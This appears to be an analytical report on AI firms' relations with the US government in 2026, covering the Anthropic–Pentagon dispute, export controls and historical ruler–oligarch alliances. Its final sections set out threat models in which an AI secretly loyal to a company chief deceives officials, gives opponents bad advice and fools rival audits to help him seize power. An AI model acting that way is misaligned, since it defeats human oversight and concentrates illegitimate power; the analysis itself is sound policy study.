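Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. When the new Congress meets in January, they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, a figure cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The 56% figure probably overstates how many votes AI changed, because voters can call many things a major factor and strong national trends also favoured Democrats.

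The industry's money did little to stop this. Musk spent about $224 million in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. In the general election, it spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, than on any other candidate, and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal filings that the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to public backlash. Only 5% of the two largest networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

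The result makes Trump less useful to companies that want new laws, because he can no longer hope to get a broad ban on state AI laws through Congress without Democratic help. He becomes more useful to companies that want to stop new laws, because he can still veto whatever the Democrats pass. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that any AI bill will have to get past an administration that prefers light regulation. To override a veto, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. They would need four Republican senators to get most bills to a final vote.

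The election therefore gave companies that fear regulation more reason to stay close to Trump, at least until his term ends in January 2029, and more reason to seek allies elsewhere. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that in early October industry leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress. By mid-October, Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, had broken with the group and started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democratic Party.

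Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports and the ties between the White House and the industry. The White House could resist a subpoena for records of Trump's calls, but Meta and xAI would find it harder to withhold their own messages from 21 May 2026. Those messages might show whether Zuckerberg and Musk changed Trump's mind or whether Sacks had convinced him before they called.

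## What happens to an AI company that refuses the government?

In February 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that it would not lift two restrictions on military use of its AI. Within a week President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a risk to national security. The dispute is the best evidence so far of what a head of government can do to an AI company whose leader refuses a demand. Nine months later Anthropic has kept both restrictions, but the Pentagon still has the right to exclude its models from defence contracts.

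### The 2025 contracts

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, and in July it signed agreements with the same ceiling with Anthropic, Google and xAI. By using four suppliers, it seemed to be following Davidson and colleagues' advice not to rely on just one.

Anthropic had a head start in classified work. Federal judge Rita Lin's *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (2026) recounts that defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir since November 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that can analyse top-secret documents. Claude Gov had looser usage rules than the public version, but they still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon objected to these restrictions at first.

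That autumn the two sides began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, with the same two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. After that, the Pentagon could hardly exempt Anthropic without reopening the question for every other AI supplier.

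### Each side's reasons

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave different kinds of reasons for the two exceptions. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but current models weren't reliable enough to power them. That objection could disappear as the models improve. He objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Restricting the government to "lawful" uses is therefore a weaker limit than it sounds, because the law dates from a time when nobody had the staff to read all those records.

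The Pentagon's main argument was that a private company could not dictate how the department used its tools in a national security emergency (S&P Global, *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone them for permission to make an exception. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses.

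This is a serious argument, especially for anyone who worries about company leaders gaining power, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. However, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks on a president who wants to use AI for domestic surveillance. Anthropic also wasn't asking to approve individual operations, and Lin found that it had offered contract language saying it had no such role.

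The two sides also disagree about how much Anthropic refused. Anthropic has consistently described only two exceptions. But in November Michael told CNBC that the company's terms also forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He also said he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to give priority to defence orders. Amodei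 pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

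Hegseth's order was potentially the most dangerous, because Amazon and Google work for the Pentagon and also supply Anthropic with computing power. It also had no legal basis. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said so that day, and the government's lawyer later agreed in court that Hegseth's announcement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". The lawyer said he didn't know why Hegseth had made it.

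The formal letters arrived on 4 March and were much narrower. They used two laws to exclude Anthropic's products from Pentagon work but left contractors free to use Claude for other customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei promised to sue, offered the military Claude at nominal cost during the changeover, and apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post he had written on 27 February.

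### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On the day Trump banned Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the military may use them "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. OpenAI nevertheless claimed three red lines, which CDO Magazine (2026) lists as domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The magazine adds that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

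The companies' stated limits were therefore very similar, but the companies differed over how to enforce them. Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid two uses whether or not they were legal. OpenAI accepted the government's formula and relied more on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices, and OpenAI operates the safety filters itself and can update them.

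It's unclear whose protection is stronger. Filters work without a court case, but they can't always distinguish a lawful investigation from the start of mass surveillance. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, but it has published only part of the contract.

OpenAI's agreement also makes one of the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic hard to understand. Michael had written that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery. Anthropic testified that it couldn't reach, change or shut down a model running on the military's isolated networks, and Michael didn't dispute this. OpenAI says its own staff have far more day-to-day control over what the military's models will do. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement within hours of blacklisting Anthropic, so technical control by a supplier can't have been its only worry.

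OpenAI told the government that its rival Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked officials to offer the same terms to every AI company, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. But OpenAI had already given the Pentagon another supplier, which was what Hegseth needed most.

### What a substitute does to a refusal

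Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon, the best alternative is worth 90, and switching has a one-time cost of 40. Losing Claude would leave the Pentagon 50 worse off before it switches, but only 10 worse off once the alternative is running. Anthropic's bargaining power therefore falls by four fifths after the switch. If no other company would supply the Pentagon on its terms, losing Claude would leave it worse off by the full 100, and it would probably have had to accept the two exceptions.

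The military was slow to replace Claude. It used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the military was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. By 20 November, according to Michael, the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain.

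An AI company can also regain its leverage by building a better model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which the NSA was using in April despite the blacklist. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix software flaws. The government was seeking more access to Mythos while replacing another Anthropic model.

### Two courts, two answers

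Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had used two laws, and the case over the second law went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin, a judge in San Francisco, took 17 days to suspend Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the first designation. That designation relied on Section 3252, a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin thought it absurd to infer that a company that had openly stated its terms was a saboteur. Her accompanying order (Lin, 2026) still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

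On 27 August she made the block permanent. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon throughout. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. MeriTalk quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing military procurement in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the designation by 2-1. The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers risks from "any person", so the majority didn't require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under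 FASCSA* (2026) says the judges relied on the government's evidence that Claude wouldn't answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate while lives were at stake.

Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, formed the majority. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

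The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed its action to Anthropic's public criticism, since the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for months without calling the company dangerous. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the designation it was reviewing followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The sequence of events partly supports the appeals court, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he made the threat conditional on the contract. But Amodei had already called for firm limits on AI surveillance in a January essay, and Michael complained about Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" in his memo justifying the designation. The contract refusal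 and the public criticism probably both mattered.

In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in effect in the meantime.

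### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The confrontation in June 2026 was much shorter and had no obvious connection to weapons or surveillance. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that no foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export rules can treat showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, and it switched both models off for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026).

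The government said it believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Its letter gave no details, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026). EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

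Anthropic and the government negotiated the return of access. In late June the government let selected users use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring full access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* gives a more concrete reason, that Anthropic had added safeguards.

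Nobody has shown that the export controls were a punishment for the Pentagon dispute. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 that month, and it did not restrict Anthropic's older models. A sincere worry about hacking would explain both decisions. But a company in Anthropic's position could not have known whether it was being punished, and the effect on its business would have been the same either way.

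### Which instruments worked

The government used or threatened six instruments against Anthropic in four months.

| Instrument | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic on 27 February | Some agencies began leaving within days. Lin suspended the order after four weeks and later blocked it permanently. |
| Pressure on contractors | Hegseth told military contractors to end all dealings with Anthropic on 27 February | No legal force, but it alarmed customers immediately. |
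| Supply-chain rules, Section 3252 | The Pentagon designated Anthropic on 3 March | Lin suspended this after 23 days and blocked it permanently in August. |
| Supply-chain rules, Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | The Pentagon designated Anthropic on 3 March | Still in force in late November. |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department restricted two models on 12 June | Both went offline worldwide the same day and stayed restricted for up to 18 days. |
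| Emergency production powers | Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act on 24 February | Not used. |

None of the government's measures made Anthropic drop the two restrictions, but some worked very well as punishment. The export controls worked fastest by far, because the company obeyed at once and had only 18 days to fight them in court. They also stopped sales to everybody, whereas the procurement ban affected a fairly small part of Anthropic's business. Before 2026, the company had expected several hundred million dollars of public-sector revenue that year. A president who wanted to hurt an AI company quickly would learn from this to use export controls, preferably just after the company had released a new model.

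Hegseth's announcement had no legal force, as the government's lawyer conceded in March, but it was effective for a while. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled within days. In February, the customers' lawyers couldn't know that the government would make this concession.

The government's power under the Defense Production Act is less clear. The government can use the Act to demand priority for its orders, but no court has decided whether it can also force a company to remove safeguards from an AI model. If the government had lost in court, it could no longer have used the Act as a threat for this purpose, and it had other suppliers.

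### What Anthropic had on its side

Anthropic's quickest and most valuable help came from the courts. Lin suspended the two broadest orders within a month, but that couldn't restore the contracts customers had already dropped. The D.C. Circuit gave no help, and the government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of defence work.

Commercial customers mattered more to Anthropic than the Pentagon's money. Anthropic estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business because of the exclusion. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing to date, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company that sold mostly to the government might have had to give in by the end of February.

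Thirty-seven people working on AI publicly supported Anthropic, telling Lin's court that the government's actions would discourage honest debate about the technology's risks. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians later supported the request for a rehearing. There is no evidence that any of this changed an official's mind. Staff would have more leverage if the government tried to make Anthropic build something its engineers objected to, because the government would then need their work.

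The Pentagon needed less from Anthropic's staff than this suggests, at least for the version of Claude it already had. Anthropic couldn't reach that copy, so the military could have ignored the contract and used it for a forbidden purpose, so long as the model didn't refuse. But the copy would soon have become outdated. Anthropic supplied the updates in June and November 2025, and officials have never tried to produce the next one without the company. They didn't seize model files, appoint new managers or order engineers to keep working. The dispute therefore shows that the government could punish one frontier AI company while relying on others, but not whether a government could run such a company after removing its leaders.

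### Partnership under threat

Other company leaders could see the consequences of refusal. Before February 2026, a leader who rejected the Pentagon's terms could expect to lose the contract. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, he could also lose the right to sell to the military through anyone else. In these conditions, an executive-state coalition could form even if the company leader mainly wanted protection from the president. To outsiders, his cooperation would look much like that of a leader who joined for land, chip licences or influence.

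There is no evidence that fear explains OpenAI's agreement. The company got a large customer on terms it said it was happy with. But a company can act out of both fear and commercial interest, and a leader's reasons can change after signing. The full D.C. Circuit could make refusal safer by overturning the September ruling, though that wouldn't affect export controls.

Refusal also didn't end Anthropic's relations with the government. Four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, Amodei signed Trump's voluntary safety accord at the White House. Two weeks later, the company asked the court to reconsider. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

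## Do alliances between business leaders and rulers last, and would AI change that?

Anthropic could take its dispute with the Pentagon to court. Partners in an executive-state coalition usually can't, because neither wants to disclose the favours they traded. Suppose a company leader gives a president loyal AI systems in return for ten years of protection from regulators. The president could keep the systems and withdraw the protection in the second year, and the company leader would have no one to enforce the deal.

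This is a commitment problem, which means that a partner can't credibly promise not to use his future strength against the other. He may be sincere, but both know that his incentives will change. *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) centres on why supporters should trust a new leader. The company leader has the same problem in reverse, because he can't easily prove that the systems he supplies won't one day follow his own orders instead of the ruler's.

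Partners can sometimes get around the problem. A ruler may keep his word to one ally because other allies are watching. A court or another outsider may punish a partner who cheats, or one partner may hold something that the other would hate to lose. Advanced AI could weaken all of these safeguards, but alliances between rulers and rich men had a mixed record long before AI.

### What investors would pay for a connection

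*Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001) measures how much ties to President Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for 31 years, were worth to companies. A Jakarta consultancy had rated the country's 25 largest business groups from one to five by how far their profits depended on political connections, and these groups had 79 listed companies. Fisman identified six episodes between 1995 and 1997 when rumours about Suharto's health worried investors on the Jakarta stock exchange, and compared the share prices of more and less dependent companies.

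In all six episodes the more dependent companies did worse, and the gap was wider when the market fell further. For every 1% that the market fell, a company's shares fell about another 0.28% for each step up the scale. Investment bankers told Fisman that the market would probably fall by 20% if Suharto died suddenly. He estimated that shares would then fall about 5.8 percentage points more per step, or 23 points more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. This estimate extrapolates a long way from much milder episodes. Fisman found no such gap in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, so the connected companies weren't simply more sensitive to bad news.

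When Suharto actually fell, in May 1998, share prices showed no clear pattern. The country was also going through riots and a currency collapse, few people were trading, and the new president was an old ally of Suharto's.

In *Betting on Hitler*, Ferguson and Voth (2008) examined what happens to companies when their political allies gain power. They studied 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange around the time Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. They counted a company as connected if one of its managers or board members had given money to the Nazis or supported them politically at an important moment, for example by signing a petition for Hitler's appointment. The 115 connected companies made up more than half of the market by value.

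Between mid-January and mid-March 1933, the connected companies' shares rose by about 7%, while the others barely moved. After accounting for differences such as size and industry, Ferguson and Voth put the advantage at 5% to 8%. They found no significant advantage in the two months before Hitler took office. Most of the gain came in the second month, after the government had suppressed the Communists and won an election, so investors seem to have doubted at first that Hitler would last. The chemical company IG Farben gave the Nazis 400,000 marks in February 1933. The estimates imply that its connection to the Nazis added about 86 million marks to its market value by March, more than 200 times the donation.

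Such effects also occur in democracies. When Senator Jim Jeffords left the Republican Party in 2001, the party lost control of the US Senate. Companies that had given heavily to the Republicans lost value equal to about 0.7% of the American stock market, according to a study cited by Ferguson and Voth.

Share prices reflect what investors expect shareholders to earn. They are useful evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong, but they are a much weaker guide to power. A company may be valuable because its owner can make the ruler change a law, or because the ruler has given him a monopoly that the ruler could cancel at any time. The Indonesian results fit the second explanation better, because a rumour about Suharto's health shouldn't have reduced the value of his friends' companies so much if those friends had had much power of their own.

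Prices also can't show whether a benefit is large but brief or small but lasting. Ignoring interest, a connection that adds 20 a year for two years is worth the same today as one that adds 4 a year for ten. Ferguson and Voth leave open how many of the German connections paid off in the end. Fritz Thyssen's certainly didn't. The steel magnate, one of Hitler's earliest big donors, broke with him in 1939 and fled the country. The regime confiscated his property and later imprisoned him.

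### Russia's bankers and their next president

In 1995 Boris Yeltsin's government in Russia was short of money and seemed likely to lose the next year's presidential election to the Communists. Several bankers lent it money and took shares in state oil and metals companies as security. Some of their banks ran the auctions for these deals and won them at low prices. The government never repaid the loans, so the bankers kept the companies.

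The timing of this scheme partly solved the commitment problem. The lenders couldn't sell the shares until September 1996, two months after the election, and a Communist president would probably have taken them back. The lenders therefore had a strong reason to help Yeltsin win. They paid for his campaign and supported him on the television channels they controlled.

Yeltsin largely kept his side of the bargain, but he couldn't bind his successor. In *Dictators and Oligarchs*, Guriev and Sonin (2007; final version 2009) say that most of the oligarchs, Russia's politically powerful tycoons, backed Vladimir Putin because he promised law and order. One of them, Boris Berezovsky, had boasted in 1996 that seven bankers controlled half the economy. One of the seven lost his influence before Putin took office, and two others, including Berezovsky, went into exile. A fourth, Mikhail Khodorkovsky,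 spent ten years in prison while the state took over most of his oil company, Yukos. The other three stayed rich and mostly kept out of Putin's way.

Guriev and Sonin use a model to explain why rich men might install a ruler who can rob them. In it, two oligarchs can either run their businesses honestly or try to grab each other's wealth. Both would be better off if neither grabbed, but each does better by grabbing, no matter what the other does. To stop them, a ruler must be strong enough that they can depose him only by acting together. But such a ruler can also rob one of them, since he needs to keep only the other happy.

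A one-round version with invented numbers shows why oligarchs might choose a strong ruler. Suppose each oligarch earns 3 if both grab and 8 if neither does, and that keeping the peace costs the ruler 1. Under a weak ruler, both grab and each gets 3. A strong ruler prevents the grabbing, which leaves 15 to divide after the cost of keeping the peace. If the ruler dictates the terms, he gives 3 to one oligarch and nothing to the other, an average of 1.5 each. If one of the oligarchs dictates the terms, he takes all 15, an average of 7.5 each. When the ruler dictates half the time, an oligarch can expect 4.5, so both would choose the strong ruler even though one of them is certain to get nothing. When the ruler dictates four times in five, the average falls to 2.7 and both would prefer the weak ruler.

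The choice is hard to undo because, if both oligarchs later wanted the strong ruler gone, he could bribe one of them to stay loyal. An American president is in a similar position with the frontier AI companies, because he needs only one of them to cooperate. He could punish Anthropic partly because OpenAI was willing to supply the Pentagon.

### An interrupted share sale and a thirty-year friendship

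Jack Ma founded the Chinese online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, whose payment app had about a billion users. In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, he criticised China's financial regulators and said its banks had a pawnshop mentality. Ant was about to sell shares worth more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale to date. The Shanghai exchange suspended the sale on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision personally. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023.

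Regulators had good reason to worry about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but left banks with nearly all the risk. Calling Ma a partner of Xi's would also be an exaggeration. The state had tolerated his business for years because it was useful, and he seems to have misjudged how freely he could criticize the state as a result. He had little leverage because the app kept working without him, so Xi could push him aside without losing what he had built.

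Suharto's friendship with Liem Sioe Liong lasted much longer. Liem was a trader who had supplied Suharto's troops in Central Java in the 1950s. After Suharto took power, Liem's Salim Group received a share of the clove import monopoly and the right to mill most of the country's flour, and it became Indonesia's largest business group. Fisman describes Liem as one of Suharto's longtime allies, and the consultancy gave his companies the same top score for political dependence as those owned by Suharto's children.

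Several things held this alliance together. Liem belonged to the ethnic Chinese minority, which many Indonesians resented, so he had no realistic hope of replacing Suharto and needed his protection. Two of Suharto's children owned about 30% of Liem's bank, so an attack on Liem would have cost the president's family money. According to *Does Democratization Promote Competition*, the family amassed an estimated $15 billion to $35 billion during Suharto's rule, and businesspeople knew that pleasing it was a route to success. If Suharto had ruined his best-known friend in business, the others would have wondered whether their own deals with him were safe.

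The alliance ended only when Suharto fell. Rioters burned Liem's house in Jakarta, panicked customers emptied their accounts at his bank, and the government took it over. Liem's sons kept the family's noodle and flour business.

Three famous cases can't show how often such alliances fail, especially since quiet ones that last attract less attention. But the cases do suggest that an alliance is safer for the ruler when the businessman can't replace him. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes work in progress with two colleagues, including a model in which a ruler's right-hand man can attempt a coup. Their work builds on an earlier paper by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, who argued that rulers often prefer mediocre assistants because capable ones are better at judging when a plot would succeed. The leader of a frontier AI company is unlikely to be mediocre,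 and the systems he supplies might make him the first businessman who doesn't need the ruler.

### Why three can be safer than two

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; later "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies", 2008) studies which ruling groups can survive when nobody can make a binding promise. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can throw out the rest, and those who remain can then do the same to each other. Everyone wants a larger share of power, but above all wants to avoid being thrown out.

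Suppose two partners have powers of 4 and 5. The stronger partner has a majority of the total by himself, so he removes the weaker. A pair is stable only if the two are exactly equal, which is unlikely and wouldn't last long if either partner's power was growing.

If a third member with a power of 3 joins, the total rises to 12, and a majority needs more than 6. No member has that much alone, but any two do together. The members with 4 and 5 could remove the third, but the member with 5 would then remove the member with 4, as in the first example. The member with 4 can foresee this, so he refuses. The member with 3 refuses to join either of the others for the same reason. All three therefore stay, even though they don't trust each other.

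A group can throw out a very strong member by the same reasoning. If somebody with a power of 10 joins these three, the total is 22 and a majority needs more than 11. The original three have 12, so they can throw him out, knowing they will be safe afterwards, whereas he would next throw out anyone who sided with him. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore find that the most powerful person is sometimes left out of the ruling group. They also conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

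A president and a company leader would be a pair, so this model predicts that the stronger would remove the weaker. But the model treats power as a single quantity, while these two have different assets. A president who removes the head of an AI company may also lose its engineers and its next AI system. The model also assumes that removal is permanent. Musk shook hands with Trump in public less than four months after their quarrel, and Ma sat in the front row when Xi met business leaders in February 2025, though neither businessman had recovered his old position.

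It isn't obvious which partner is stronger. A company leader who expects his AI to improve quickly may think he will soon be the stronger one, while the president thinks command of the army is decisive. If both expect to win an eventual fight between them, they can form an alliance that one of them should have refused.

### When AI can replace the ally

Davidson and colleagues argue that somebody who took power with human help could later replace everybody who helped, "including their closest allies, with loyal AI systems". Rulers have always been able to betray one ally, but not all of them at once, as a ruler with a loyal AI workforce could. Because he would no longer need businessmen, he would also care less about his reputation for keeping promises than Suharto, who had to think about what other businessmen would say if he ruined Liem.

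Whether the ruler or the company leader is in more danger depends on how far this has gone. In an example with invented numbers, the alliance is worth 100 a year, and the ruler gets 60 and the company leader 40. Each is tempted to betray the other if he could keep more than his current share on his own.

| Situation | Ruler could keep alone | Company leader could keep alone | Who is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
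| The state needs the company for every new model | 30 | 5 | Neither |
| The state can run and improve the models itself | 85 | 5 | Company leader |
| The state depends on systems that answer to their maker | 20 | 80 | Ruler |

The first row is closest to the situation in 2026, when the Pentagon couldn't have updated its copy of Claude without Anthropic's staff. That dependence protects company leaders as a group better than it protects any one of them.

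The situation in the second row could arise if AI systems learn to do AI research with little human help. A government with a good enough copy of one could then use it to build the next. The company leader might still avoid a break by offering to accept less, say 10 a year instead of 40. That would leave the ruler with 90, more than the 85 he could keep alone. The alliance would survive, but the company leader would be more like an employee. The ruler might remove him anyway if he suspected that the company had built a hidden loyalty into the systems.

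A company leader who foresees this has a reason to attack first. Suppose the alliance would last ten years and the winner of a fight would get everything, worth 1,000 in total. If the company leader expects 40 every year, he gives up 400 by attacking, so he needs more than a 40% chance of winning. If he expects 40 in the first year and only 10 in each of the other nine, he gives up 130 and needs more than a 13% chance. These figures assume that he gets nothing if he loses, and the prospect of prison would make him more cautious. But expecting to lose his position makes a risky plot much more attractive, even if the ruler has done nothing wrong yet.

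The third row is the case a ruler has most reason to fear. An AI system secretly loyal to its owner could disobey the ruler on the day of a coup, and Davidson and colleagues point out that it could also give its owner's opponents bad advice on technical and strategic questions. A president who asked his partner's AI whether to trust his partner would be a natural target for such advice. A ruler who worries about this has his own reason to strike early, so the two could end up fighting because each fears that the other is about to attack.

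Either the company leader or the head of government could also be wrong about whom the AI obeys. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* notes that an AI that truly serves a chief executive would look the same from the outside as one that is using him and will turn on him later.

### What each partner could ask for

A cautious company leader might ask for shared control of the models, so that nobody could retrain them or change whom they obey without both partners' approval. This might work while the models run on computers that both sides can inspect. It fails if either side can make a private copy, because that side could then change the copy without the other's approval. Shared control also doesn't remove a loyalty that one partner built into the models beforehand.

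In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the US government partly nationalises AI and a committee ends up jointly controlling the most powerful systems. The chief executive of the leading company is one of several members, and no single member controls the AI. *AI 2027* doesn't present this as a good arrangement, since it concentrates an extreme amount of power in a few people.

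Their later piece, also fiction, describes how such a committee could fail. In August 2027 the chief executive, who fears that the government is about to push him aside, has one generation of AI make the next secretly loyal to him. The president then creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, which takes away the chief executive's special access and makes decisions by vote. But the AI it supervises is already loyal to him, and when other members think about grabbing more power, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Years later he controls the country from behind a powerless president.

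The chief executive in this story strikes early for the same reason as the one in the numerical example. His plot also depends on generous assumptions: developers can give AI whatever goals they choose, nobody can reliably check those goals afterwards, and one company is well ahead. The team's guesses of how likely a chief executive is to become dictator this way range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. A story can't confirm these numbers, but it shows that when joint control begins may matter more than the voting rules.

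Rival suppliers, whose AIs can check each other, protect the ruler much better than they protect the company leader. In the AI Futures story, the rival companies insist on auditing the leading company's AI but find nothing, because their own AI is several months behind and the stronger AI can fool their tests. Such an audit should work better when the gap between companies is smaller. Company leaders can protect themselves by having many other customers, as Anthropic did in 2026. That makes a break with the president survivable, though it doesn't stop the president from attacking.

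If the arithmetic of Acemoglu and colleagues is roughly right, a third partner, such as a general or the leader of a second AI company, could help protect both the company leader and the head of government. The protection lasts only while no member has more than half of the total power. In the group with powers of 3, 4 and 5, once the strongest member's power passes 7, the combined power of the other two, he is safe from them and can remove them. Such a change might take decades in ordinary politics, but a company whose AI was improving itself might achieve it in months, before the other two members had agreed that there was a problem.

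A third partner also adds another person who might leak the group's secrets. The protections that keep the partners honest with each other would make the alliance last longer, which wouldn't help anyone outside it, and voters would be better off if it had never formed.

Independent courts are probably the best protection for both partners. They can enforce contracts and stop a president from ruining a company out of spite, as Judge Lin partly did for Anthropic. But a dangerous coalition would try to weaken the courts along with other checks on its power, and the more it succeeded, the less protection the weaker partner would have from the stronger one.

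### How long an alliance needs to last

Unstable alliances can still do harm, and these problems may not prevent them from forming. A company leader who expects betrayal might refuse to join, and a president who fears hidden loyalties might refuse the systems. Some will refuse for these reasons, but the Russian oligarchs backed Putin, and in Guriev and Sonin's model it can be rational to choose a ruler who will probably rob somebody if the expected gains are large enough.

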